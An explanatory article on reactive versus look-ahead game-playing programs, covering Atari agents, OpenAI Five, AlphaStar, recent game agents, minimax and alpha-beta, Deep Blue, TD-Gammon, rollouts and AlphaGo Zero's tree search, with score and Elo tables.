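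The later successes relied on more than reacting to the current state. Go-Explore depends on saved games during training, which a player in the real world doesn't have, and Agent57 has a recurrent network, so it remembers more than the last few frames. Agent57 also needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play, to pass the human score in its slowest game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a person who sees the key, the ladder and the skull can work out a route in the first minute. Planning may not be necessary for a high score in that game, but a player that can plan, and that knows what keys and ladders are for, might need far less experience.

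### A slow planner as a teacher

Atari games also allow a direct comparison between planning and reacting, because a computer can try out moves in a simulator, a running copy of the game. O'Toole, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark* that a planner that does this needs no training. It spends a fixed amount of computation on each move and treats the simulator as a black box that returns the next state and the reward. Learned players need long training but no simulator during play.

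In 2014, Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared players that look ahead with players that do not. Their planner used the Atari emulator to simulate thousands of possible futures before each move. It scored far more than the 2013 version of DQN but was much too slow to play in real time. They then trained a network to pick the same actions as the planner, using four frames as input, as DQN did.

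A player trained by simple imitation sooner or later makes a mistake that the planner would never have made, and ends up in a situation missing from its training examples. Guo and colleagues' best imitator played some of the training games itself while the planner recorded what it would have done at each point, so the imitator could learn to recover from its own mistakes.

The table gives average scores. Its last column adds the longer-trained DQN of 2015, which Guo and colleagues couldn't have included and which was tested under somewhat different conditions.

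| Game | DQN (2013) | Imitator | Planner | DQN (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,388 | 7,233 | 6,846 |
| Breakout | 168 | 215 | 406 | 401 |
| Enduro | 470 | 601 | 788 | 302 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 21 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 13,189 | 18,850 | 10,596 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,701 | 3,257 | 5,286 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 670 | 2,354 | 1,976 |

The planner beat the 2013 DQN at all seven games, and the imitator beat it at six. The share of the planner's advantage over DQN that the imitator kept varied widely, from about two thirds in Q*bert and Seaquest to a fifth in Breakout and 5% in Space Invaders. Some of the missing points may be impossible to get by reacting to the screen. The planner could run the actual game forward, so it could find out exactly when and where the next enemy shot would fall, even if nothing on the screen showed this.

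The 2015 scores make the case for planning look weaker. With more training and a better learning method, DQN nearly caught up with the planner in Breakout, clearly passed it in Seaquest, and beat the imitator at four games. Much of the original gap between planning and reacting was therefore due to how little training the reactive player had received. The planner still led at six of the seven games, without any training.

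### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Most mistakes in an Atari game have consequences within seconds. In Dota 2, where two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, a bad decision in the opening may lose a team the match half an hour later. OpenAI's program for the game, OpenAI Five, made about 7.5 decisions a second, or some 20,000 in a 45-minute match. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected games this long to require new methods that split the task into subgoals.

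OpenAI Five played Dota 2 without look-ahead or a model of the game. Each of its five heroes was controlled by a copy of the same network, which received game data through a programming interface instead of from the screen. The core of the network was a large *LSTM*, a kind of recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory and what to discard. OpenAI trained it by having it play against itself and earlier versions, with a discount factor that gave distant rewards much more weight than DQN's did. In the 2018 version, OpenAI raised the factor during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. At 0.9997, a reward five minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one.

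In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game. OpenAI then let the public play against it for three days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 competitive games. Both the OG match and the public games allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, so neither tested it on the full game.

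DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, also had an LSTM and did no search during play. StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army and can see only the parts of the map near their own units. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then played in a league of AlphaStar versions, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2019 that it had reached Grandmaster, the game's highest rank, with all three races and stood above 99.8% of ranked human players.

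AlphaStar learned part of its long-term strategy from human players. During training, it received extra rewards for following the order in which people produced their first buildings and units in recorded games. Random exploration rarely finds such long sequences, so people had already solved part of the problem that DQN failed to solve in Montezuma's Revenge.

An early version of AlphaStar also lost a game in a way that fits the usual criticism of reactive players. In a live match in January 2019, the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz repeatedly flew a transport with a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them, and the transport withdrew. Komincz used the time to build a stronger army and won. But this version was a prototype that had trained for only a week with a new, more restricted view of the map, and its predecessors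 had just won all ten of their games against Komincz and another professional. It might have lost because it had too little practice against this trick. Forgetting the transport between visits is not an obvious explanation, because AlphaStar had a memory. One game is not enough to tell whether look-ahead would have prevented the loss.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar show that a player with memory and enough practice can handle long games against strong opponents without searching. Memory helps because Dota 2 and StarCraft II hide information, and an earlier observation may have shown much that the current one leaves out. These results are therefore not evidence about strictly reactive players, which have no memory.

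### One network for many games

Each of these networks played one game, and DQN had to learn each of its 49 games from scratch. Newer agents try to play many commercial games with a single network, mostly by imitating human players.

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 40,000 hours of gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that show the player's gamepad in a corner of the picture, so software could read which buttons the player was pressing. NitroGen is about as close to strictly reactive as a modern game player gets, because it outputs the next 16 gamepad actions from a single frame, whereas DQN used a few frames.

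Magne and colleagues also tried giving the network more past frames, spaced further apart, and found no benefit. Their choice of test made this result likely, so it is not strong evidence that memory is unnecessary. The 30 test tasks last from a few seconds to a few minutes, and were picked because the first screen shows enough to make clear what to do. The researchers also removed stretches of video in which the player was idle at least half the time, because otherwise the network did nothing too often. That probably removed some of the moments when people had stopped to think.

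Within those limits, NitroGen does well. It can fight enemies, jump between platforms and explore, and it did about as well in levels that the game generates afresh each time as in fixed levels that it might have memorized. To test how well these skills transfer to a new game, Magne and colleagues left one game out of the training, then trained the network further on 30 hours of that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on those 30 hours. In a 3D action role-playing game, the earlier training raised success by 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but by only 5% in tasks that depended on the game's own special mechanics, apparently because dodging and running work in much the same way from one game to the next. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 50% would count as 25%.

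Magne and colleagues write that NitroGen "only reacts to the short context it sees" and can't plan over long horizons or follow instructions in words. They present it as a foundation that later training could extend with better planning. The limitation follows fairly directly from looking at one frame. If a character walks down a corridor, finds a locked door and turns back, the screen may look the same as it did before, and NitroGen has no record that the door is locked. Poor exploration is probably not the cause, since the network learned from people who had already found the way through their games.

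Agents that use language models can carry more information forward. *Lumine* (Tan, 2025) describes an agent that looks at the screen, reasons in words only when necessary, and presses keys and moves the mouse. It completed a storyline of about five hours in the role-playing game Genshin Impact. Its training used 2,400 hours of recorded play, and according to *Lumine* it could also carry out missions in games it had never seen. But reasoning in words doesn't guarantee good planning. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which uses the company's Gemini model, still had trouble with long-term planning and multi-step tasks, and its memory was limited.

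*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026), which appeared in December, reports a large step forward. The model trained on more than 10,000 hours of play in 134 games. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and the main story of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23, working from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. It also finished the story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was not in its training data. People take about 27.3 hours on average to finish the main Cyberpunk story, according to figures quoted in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

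Lumine 2 is hard to classify as either reactive or predictive. It is not strictly reactive, because it keeps a detailed record of the last 24 seconds of play and a longer record covering several minutes, which Faisal says contains its earlier reasoning. It chooses its actions without searching through simulated futures, but its written reasoning may well include predictions, such as what will happen if it attacks a guard.

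According to Zou, low-level control, such as aiming and steering, is no longer the main obstacle. The recurring failures involve remembering what the agent has seen and *in-context learning*, which means picking up something new during play without changing the network's weights. Zou does not list look-ahead among the main problems.

The choice of games may partly explain that. A story game such as Cyberpunk 2077 shows the current objective on the screen and marks the destination on a map, so the designers have already done much of the long-term planning. A player who dies usually restarts from a recent save, so most mistakes lose the player little progress. Faisal notes that the published results don't include the number of attempts Lumine 2 needed.

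EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players trade, form alliances and fight wars, offers much less guidance. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) chose it as a research setting and listed the abilities it demands, including memory that lasts far longer than today's models can manage and planning over weeks, months or even years.

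## How does a program look ahead?

O saved the draw in noughts and crosses by assuming that X would always choose the reply that was worst for O. Researchers call this method *minimax*. The same method works for bigger games, but a program can rarely search them to the end. In chess or checkers, it has to stop after a certain number of plies and estimate how good the resulting positions are.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes a program that looks ahead as having two main functions. The search function works through the possible moves, and the evaluation function scores each position where the search stops. Deep Blue had this design, as did the chess, checkers and Othello programs that Plaat worked on as a student.

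### Minimax on a small tree

Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function gives these scores, from the program's point of view:

```
            program to move
            /             \
           A               B
         /   \           /   \
       +3     −5       +1     +2
```

Minimax scores A as −5 and B as +1, because it assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score. The program therefore plays B, whereas a hopeful player would pick A because it can lead to +3.

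For a search of any depth, write e(s) for the evaluation function and f(s, a) for the model. The value of a state s after a search of d plies is

- V(s, 0) = e(s)
- V(s, d) = maxₐ V(f(s, a), d − 1) if the program is to move
- V(s, d) = minₐ V(f(s, a), d − 1) if the opponent is to move

and if the game ends during the search, the program uses the actual result instead of an estimate.

In this tree, minimax is the right choice even against fairly weak opponents. Suppose the opponent picks the wrong reply with probability q. On average, A is worth 3q − 5(1 − q) = 8q − 5, and B is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. A is worth more than B only if q is greater than 6/7.

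Lookahead search slightly misjudges strong opponents. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, point out that a player who looks two moves ahead predicts the opponent's reply as if the opponent looked only one move ahead. On its turn, the opponent may also look two moves ahead and choose a different move.

### Skipping branches with alpha-beta

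A program can often skip part of the tree without changing its choice. Suppose it examines B first and finds that B is worth +1. It then turns to A and sees the reply worth −5. The opponent could play that reply, so A is worth at most −5, which is worse than B. The program doesn't need to look at A's other reply, even if that reply is worth +1,000. This technique is called *alpha-beta pruning*. Alpha is the score the program can already count on, beta is the limit the opponent can already hold it to, and the program abandons a position as soon as its value can't fall between the two.

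The order in which the program examines moves and replies affects how many positions it can skip. If it looks at A's +3 reply first, it still has to look at the −5. If it starts with A instead of B, it has to examine all four positions, because a guaranteed −5 is too low to rule anything out.

One good reply is enough to show that a move is bad, so with the best possible move order, the program needs to examine only one move instead of all b at every second ply. A search of d plies then takes about b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d. (For even d, the exact minimum is 2b^(d/2) − 1, which is three of the four positions in the small tree.) With 30 moves per position and six plies, the program examines about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million. It can therefore search about twice as deep in the same computing time. With the worst order, alpha-beta still examines all b^d positions.

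A program can't know the best order in which to search moves without already knowing the best move, so it guesses. Programs usually try captures first. They also search one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that looked best in the previous round. Repeating the search adds little time, because the last round takes much longer than all the earlier ones together. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists this *iterative deepening* among the main improvements to alpha-beta, along with a table of positions already searched. The table helps because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. According to the survey *Computer Chess and Search*, the MIT program Mac Hack Six had a table of this kind in the 1960s and could beat most casual players.

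### The horizon effect

Alpha-beta chooses a move with the same value as plain minimax does when both search to the same depth, so it makes the same kinds of mistakes. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, described the best-known of these mistakes in 1973 and named it the *horizon effect*.

Suppose the program's bishop has no escape and the opponent is about to take it. Chess players count a bishop as three pawns, so the program should accept a score of −3. It searches three plies: its own move, the reply and its next move. It finds it can push a pawn to attack a rook, which counts as five. If the opponent takes the bishop, the program takes the rook and comes out two ahead. The opponent will therefore take the pawn instead, and the search ends with the program only one pawn down. Since −1 looks better than −3, the program gives up the pawn.

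On the next turn the bishop still has no escape, and the program is now heading for a score of −4. If it has another pawn, it may sacrifice that too, because each sacrifice delays the loss of the bishop just long enough to push it beyond the depth of the search.

A search can also stop in the middle of an exchange. If the last ply is a queen taking a defended pawn, the evaluation function counts the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen that follows. Shannon warned in 1950 that a program should evaluate only quiet positions, and the usual remedy is *quiescence search*. When the program reaches its planned depth, it keeps examining captures, and sometimes checks, until neither side gains by making another. Either player can decline to capture and accept the score of the current position. With quiescence search, the three-ply search would include the capture of the bishop after the pawn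 sacrifice, score the sacrifice at −4 and reject it.

Quiescence search doesn't help when the threat is a quiet move. If the opponent must first cut off the bishop's escape with an ordinary pawn move, a search that continues only with captures won't find that move. Many programs therefore also use *extensions*, which search certain lines deeper than the rest. For example, a program may not count a move with only one sensible reply toward the depth limit, so that a delaying sacrifice no longer pushes what follows beyond that limit.

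### Deep Blue

Deep Blue ran these methods on special hardware. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a thesis about the computer and its match with Kasparov, describes 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors and gives an average speed of 200 million moves a second. Deep Blue's designers reported about 100 million positions a second when the board was full of threats and about 200 million in quiet play. Schaeffer puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second.

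Deep Blue searched about 12 plies deep on average in three minutes. At 200 million positions a second and 30 moves per position, plain minimax would need about 84 years to reach that depth, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering would need about seven seconds. Deep Blue also used part of its time for extensions. When a player had only one good move, the program added credit to that line, and once the line had enough credit, the program searched it extra plies deep. It searched some forcing lines to 30 plies or more.

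The evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, and others described things such as king safety. Deep Blue also had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, prepared by grandmasters, and databases that gave the correct result for every endgame with five or fewer pieces. In those positions it could look up part or all of the answer, like the dictionary player that Shannon had imagined.

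Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and planned to play "anticomputer" chess in the May 1997 rematch. Players believed that computers calculated open attacks well but had no long-term plans, so Kasparov aimed for blocked positions with slow maneuvering. This worked in the first game. In the second, he offered a pawn to distract Deep Blue from its attack, but the computer didn't take it. Hoekenga writes that the machine appeared to be following a long-term strategy, but it could decline the pawn without one if its search and its 8,000 features together gave another move a higher score.

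Kasparov resigned that game, and the next day people following the match online showed how to reach a draw from the final position. The next three games were draws. In the last game, Kasparov played an opening move out of order and resigned after Deep Blue's 19th move, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

The match shows that deep search can reach the world champion's level, although six games are too few to show which player was stronger. The last game gives little evidence about search, because the knight sacrifice that punished Kasparov's mistake came from the opening book, so people had worked it out beforehand.

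Strong human players rely much less on calculation than programs do. Hoekenga describes a 1938 study in which the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud. Grandmasters examined better possibilities than somewhat weaker players did, but not more of them. The psychologist Neil Charness followed a player who rose from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters in nine years, and found that he calculated no more extensively at the end than at the start. His knowledge had improved instead. A program can also rely more on knowledge by combining a better evaluation function with a shallower search, and in backgammon it almost has to.

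### TD-Gammon and the value of one more ply

In backgammon, two players race their checkers around a board according to rolls of two dice. The dice can give 21 different rolls, and a player can play each roll in about 20 ways. Looking one turn further ahead therefore multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 30 or 40 in chess. The article *Backgammon AI* calls look-ahead "the chief crutch of most game-playing programs" and concludes that backgammon programs probably have to do without it.

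Dice also change the calculation. Neither player chooses the roll, so the program can't take a maximum or minimum over it and takes a weighted average instead:

V(s) = Σ P(roll) × (value of the best move for that roll)

Each double has a probability of 1/36, and every other roll has a probability of 2/36. "Best" means best for whoever is moving, so on the opponent's turn it is the move with the lowest value for the program.

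*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that got most of its strength from evaluating positions. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a neural network to estimate how many points a player could expect to win from a position, with one point for a normal win and two for a more decisive one. The network played both sides during training. As with DQN, each update moved earlier estimates toward later ones, but TD-Gammon estimated the value of positions instead of actions.

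At first the network played at random, and games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games it was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, the new program was clearly better than every earlier one.

The first version of TD-Gammon looked one ply ahead by comparing the positions that its legal moves led to, although Tesauro calls this playing without look-ahead. The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the candidate moves often differed by only about a hundredth. The comparison could still work because all the candidates led to similar positions, so the network made nearly the same error on each and the errors mostly canceled.

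Later versions also considered the opponent's possible rolls and replies, but only for the four or five moves that looked best after one ply. The last versions searched three plies.

| Version | Plies | Training games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 300,000 | Three world-class players | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 2 | 800,000 | Top players at the 1992 World Cup | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
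| 2.1 | 2 | 1,500,000 | Bill Robertie, former world champion | Lost 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 3 | 1,500,000 | Neil Kazaros, a leading player | Won 6 points in 20 games |

The added plies may not explain the whole improvement, because training increased as well and luck alone could easily move a 40-game total by eight points. Versions 2.1 and 3.0 allow a fairer comparison because their networks were the same size and had the same amount of training. According to the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*, the estimated gain from the third ply was 0.07 to 0.08 points per game. That small gain matters at the top level, since version 2.1 was, by Robertie's estimate, only a few hundredths of a point per game behind the best human players. In its abstract, *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) also reports that the network rivals human experts without look-ahead and surpasses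 the best of them with a shallow search.

Searching deeper helps most in positions that the network evaluates poorly. Kit Woolsey, then one of the top-ranked players in the world, analyzed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and concluded that its strengths were the opposite of a chess computer's. He found that it played better than people in vague positions that call for judgment, but that people could beat it by calculating in some technical positions near the end of the game. Tesauro expected a three-ply search to remove many of those endgame errors.

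### Playing the game out thousands of times

A program can also look far ahead by examining only a sample of the possible futures. Backgammon experts have long used computers this way to settle arguments about past games. In a *rollout*, the computer makes a candidate move and then plays the game to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls, using a fixed policy for both sides. The average result is the estimated value of the move. Because of rollouts by TD-Gammon, tournament players gave up an opening play that nearly all experts had favored for 30 years.

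In the mid-1990s, Tesauro and Gregory Galperin had a program use rollouts to choose its moves during a game. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (2025) explain why this is feasible when deep full search isn't. The computation for a full search grows as B^D, where B is the number of possibilities per ply and D is the depth. Simulating N games for each of B candidate moves takes computation proportional to about N × B × D, so doubling the depth only doubles the computation.

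Simulating the games still took a lot of computation. The candidate moves often differ by about 0.01 points, so each might need 10,000 simulated games or more. The program saved work by dropping a candidate once it was very unlikely to be the best, or so close to the best that the choice didn't matter. Even so, one move took about a million simulated decisions, and the researchers used a supercomputer.

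The table shows how many points each player lost per move, on average, compared with the best move in about 800 test positions. Lin-1, Lin-2 and Lin-3 used very simple networks, and the last two rows are larger networks trained like TD-Gammon. For those two, the program stopped each simulated game after 11 or 7 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. The ranges cover results from faster and more thorough rollouts.

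| Player | Loss per move, alone | Loss per move, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Lin-2 | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Lin-1 | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Lin-3 | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |
| Small network | 0.0152 | 0.0032–0.0043 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, one ply | 0.0120 | 0.0018–0.0027 |

TD-Gammon's ordinary two-ply search lost 0.0084 points per move, about 30% less than with one ply. Rollouts removed 78% to 85% of the one-ply loss. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move, so TD-Gammon with rollouts may already have been better than any person. The most thorough version took 65 seconds per move, and the faster one took 18. The last row probably makes the program look somewhat better than it was, because the same network had produced the ratings of the test moves.

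The simple networks show the effect more cleanly because they weren't used to produce those ratings. In actual games, Lin-1 lost to one-ply TD-Gammon by an average of 0.52 points without rollouts and 0.01 with them. Simulation had turned what the researchers call a bad intermediate player into the equal of a strong one, without further training. But rollouts couldn't entirely replace knowledge. The random player with rollouts still lost three times as much per move as Lin-1 did without them.

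A rollout measures how well a move works if both sides then follow a fixed policy. If the policy plays badly, a good move that needs an accurate follow-up may look poor. Playing to the end avoids the horizon effect, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated moves are. Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers later developed for Go, reduces this problem by improving the choice of simulated moves as it searches.

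### When deeper search gives worse moves

Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal independently showed that a deeper minimax search can make a program play worse. This can happen because minimax treats its estimates as exact. It picks out the highest and lowest scores, and extreme scores are more likely than others to be wrong.

A simple model shows how the errors can grow. Every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. It is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Suppose wins are scattered at random and equally common at every depth. The share p of won positions then satisfies 1 − p = p², so p is about 62%. Suppose also that the evaluation function gets a random 5% of positions wrong.

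Now search one ply. A lost position looks won if the program misjudges either of the two positions that follow, which happens nearly 10% of the time. A won position usually has only one winning move, and it looks lost if the program misjudges the result of that move but not the other. This happens a little less than 5% of the time. Averaged over all positions and carried on for more plies, the error rate grows like this:

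| Plies searched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions misjudged | 5.0% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 8.7% | 10.6% |

After four plies the error rate has more than doubled, so a program that searches this game longer evaluates its moves less accurately.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that wins are scattered at random. In most real games, neighboring positions resemble each other. A chess player who is a queen ahead, for example, usually has many winning moves. In the extreme case, both moves win whenever a position is won. A won position then looks lost only if the program misjudges both of the positions that follow, which happens 0.25% of the time. After two plies, the program misjudges fewer than 1% of positions, whether won or lost. This case is unrealistically favorable to search because no move could be a mistake, and real games lie somewhere between the two cases.

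Real games also help the program because some lines end within the search and give it exact results. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson tested the chess program Belle at several depths and found that each extra ply was worth roughly 200 rating points on average, although the gains shrank as the search got deeper. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% against them.

In some positions, a deeper search does worse than a shallower one, even in chess. In 2010, Nau and several colleagues reported finding such positions in two kinds of chess endgame, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle. Their simulations suggest that this is most likely when there are many moves to choose from, neighboring positions differ a lot in value, and the evaluation function can give only a few different scores.

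Looking further ahead can also lower a group's total payoff when several players do it at once, for a reason unrelated to errors. Mirrokni and colleagues found that in one class of games where players share resources, those who consider only the immediate effect of their moves always reach at least a fixed fraction of the best possible total, while those who look two moves ahead can end up with almost none of it. In auctions for advertising slots, the result is reversed, and short-sighted players can do arbitrarily badly. This harm can't arise between two chess players, because one player's gain is always the other's loss, so their total never changes.

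## How much stronger is the same network when it can search?

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind presented in 2017, has an *Elo* rating of 3,055 when its neural network picks moves directly and 5,185 when the same network guides a search. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

Programs that differ in whether they search usually differ in other ways too. The Atari planner and DQN, for example, were also trained differently. In this comparison, researchers run the same trained network with and without search and change nothing else.

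### Monte Carlo tree search

Plain minimax is poorly suited to Go because the first player can place a stone on any of 361 points, and there are about 17 billion ways to play the first four plies. AlphaGo Zero therefore uses *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of positions unevenly, with most of the search going to promising moves.

As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each move, and the other is a value between −1 and +1. For each move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of visits so far N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it has reached through that move. It then repeats four steps, and one round of them is a *simulation*:

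1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U until the line leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: run the network once on that position to get its value and its move probabilities.
4. Back-up: go back along the line, add one visit to each move and update its average with the new value. The sign flips at every ply, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

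U is an exploration bonus,

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 16 visits to three possible moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

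The next simulation goes through B, even though A has the higher probability and the better average. If it ends in a position worth +0.58, B's average rises to 0.18 and the program looks at B again. If the position is worth −0.42, B's average drops to −0.02 and the program goes back to A.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the best average, because a single lucky evaluation can give a rarely visited move a high average.

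The name "Monte Carlo tree search" comes from earlier Go programs, which evaluated a position by playing fast random games from it, like the rollouts in backgammon. AlphaGo Zero evaluates positions with its network instead (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). It still needs an exact model of the game, because its search uses the rules of Go to work out each new position.

Unlike minimax, this search averages the values below a move. A few inaccurate evaluations therefore affect the result less, but the program is also slower to lower its estimate of a move when it finds a strong reply. If a move has averaged +0.3 over 100 visits and the program then finds a reply that makes it worth −0.7, the average falls below zero only after 43 visits to that reply.

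### The search as a teacher

AlphaGo Zero also used this search to train the network. It started with random weights and played against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For every position it recorded the share of visits that each move received, π(a), and the eventual result z, which was +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network's value v and probabilities p(a) to reduce

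(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a),

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term pulls the value toward the actual result. The second pulls the probabilities toward the visit shares.

Suppose the search makes 400 of its 1,600 visits in the example to A, 1,120 to B and 80 to C. The shares are 25%, 70% and 5%, whereas the network gave the moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The second term is 1.09 with those probabilities, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network matched the shares exactly. After enough training on positions like this, the network gives B the highest probability before the search starts, so the search can spend its time on what happens after B.

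Guo and colleagues' Atari network also learned by imitating a planner, but the planner never improved. In AlphaGo Zero, a better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better training examples for the network.

After 36 hours of training, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

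AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn *ladders*, chases that can run across the whole board and that human beginners learn early. This may be because a player has to follow a ladder for dozens of moves to see its result. People can do that easily because each move is nearly forced, but the early network would not yet have learned which moves were forced.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tried to save time by giving each position only as much search as it seemed to need. For about the same total effort, the resulting visit shares were closer to those of a very deep search, but the networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. Braun suggests one explanation is that the shallow searches mostly repeated the network's existing predictions, which left it little to learn from them.

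### What search adds in Go and chess

For the main test, Silver and colleagues trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. They entered it in a tournament against older versions of AlphaGo, with five seconds per move, both with search and without. Without search, the network played the move to which it gave the highest probability.

| Player | Known for | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | | 3,055 |
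| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 of 60 online games against top professionals, 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | | 5,185 |

Taken literally, the 2,130-point difference means that the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against itself with search. Nobody can check that figure by playing, and ratings this far apart depend on games against a chain of opponents in between. But even with half the difference, the network alone would win only about one game in 460.

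The network alone is still a strong player. It is only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors, so it should score about 37% against that program.

The 2,130-point difference is the gain from adding search to this particular network during play. It leaves out what the network had already gained by learning from searches in training, so it understates how much look-ahead contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength. But a network that guides a search has to be fast, and a larger, slower one built to play alone might do better. We therefore can't use the figure to determine how far the best possible reactive Go player would be behind the best predictive one.

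There is a similar comparison for chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, were mainly testing a network of their own that plays without search, but they also entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in their tournament. Leela is an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero's method. Each program played in three versions, which also tried to solve 10,000 chess puzzles:

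| | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, Elo | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Choosing a move from state values takes one ply of look-ahead, although Ruoss and colleagues count "value alone" as playing without search. AlphaZero gains 215 points and Leela 126 with that first ply, though some of the gain may come from the value output being better than the policy output. Going from one ply to 400 simulations adds another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela.

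Search adds 693 Elo points in total for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. The policy alone would score about 2% against the full AlphaZero and 4% against the full Leela. In the puzzles, where a player has to get the whole sequence of moves right, search eliminated at least 90% of both networks' failures.

The gains are smaller than in Go, but the two results aren't directly comparable. AlphaGo Zero had time for perhaps 20,000 simulations per move instead of 400, and Elo points from different games and tournaments don't measure the same thing.

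A better network can make up for a lot of search. Leela looking one ply ahead is only 52 points behind AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues warn that comparisons between programs have many caveats because the networks differ in design and training.

### How the gain grows with more search

Braun measured the effect of search over a much wider range, using a small chess network that cost $43 in computer rental to train. The network played against versions of the chess program Stockfish that were limited to examining a fixed number of positions per move.

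| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating comes from 100 games and could easily be off by 50 points. With the two largest budgets, the program examined several lines at once to save time. This makes each simulation slightly less useful, so the last two gains may be a little too low. Even so, the first 100 simulations clearly add more to the rating than the next 99,900.

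In a separate test, Braun kept the network and the opponent fixed and raised the budget from 200 to 1,600 simulations. The network's score rose from 32% to 75%. The fitted trend was about 81 Elo points per doubling, so a player with twice its opponent's simulations should score about 61%.

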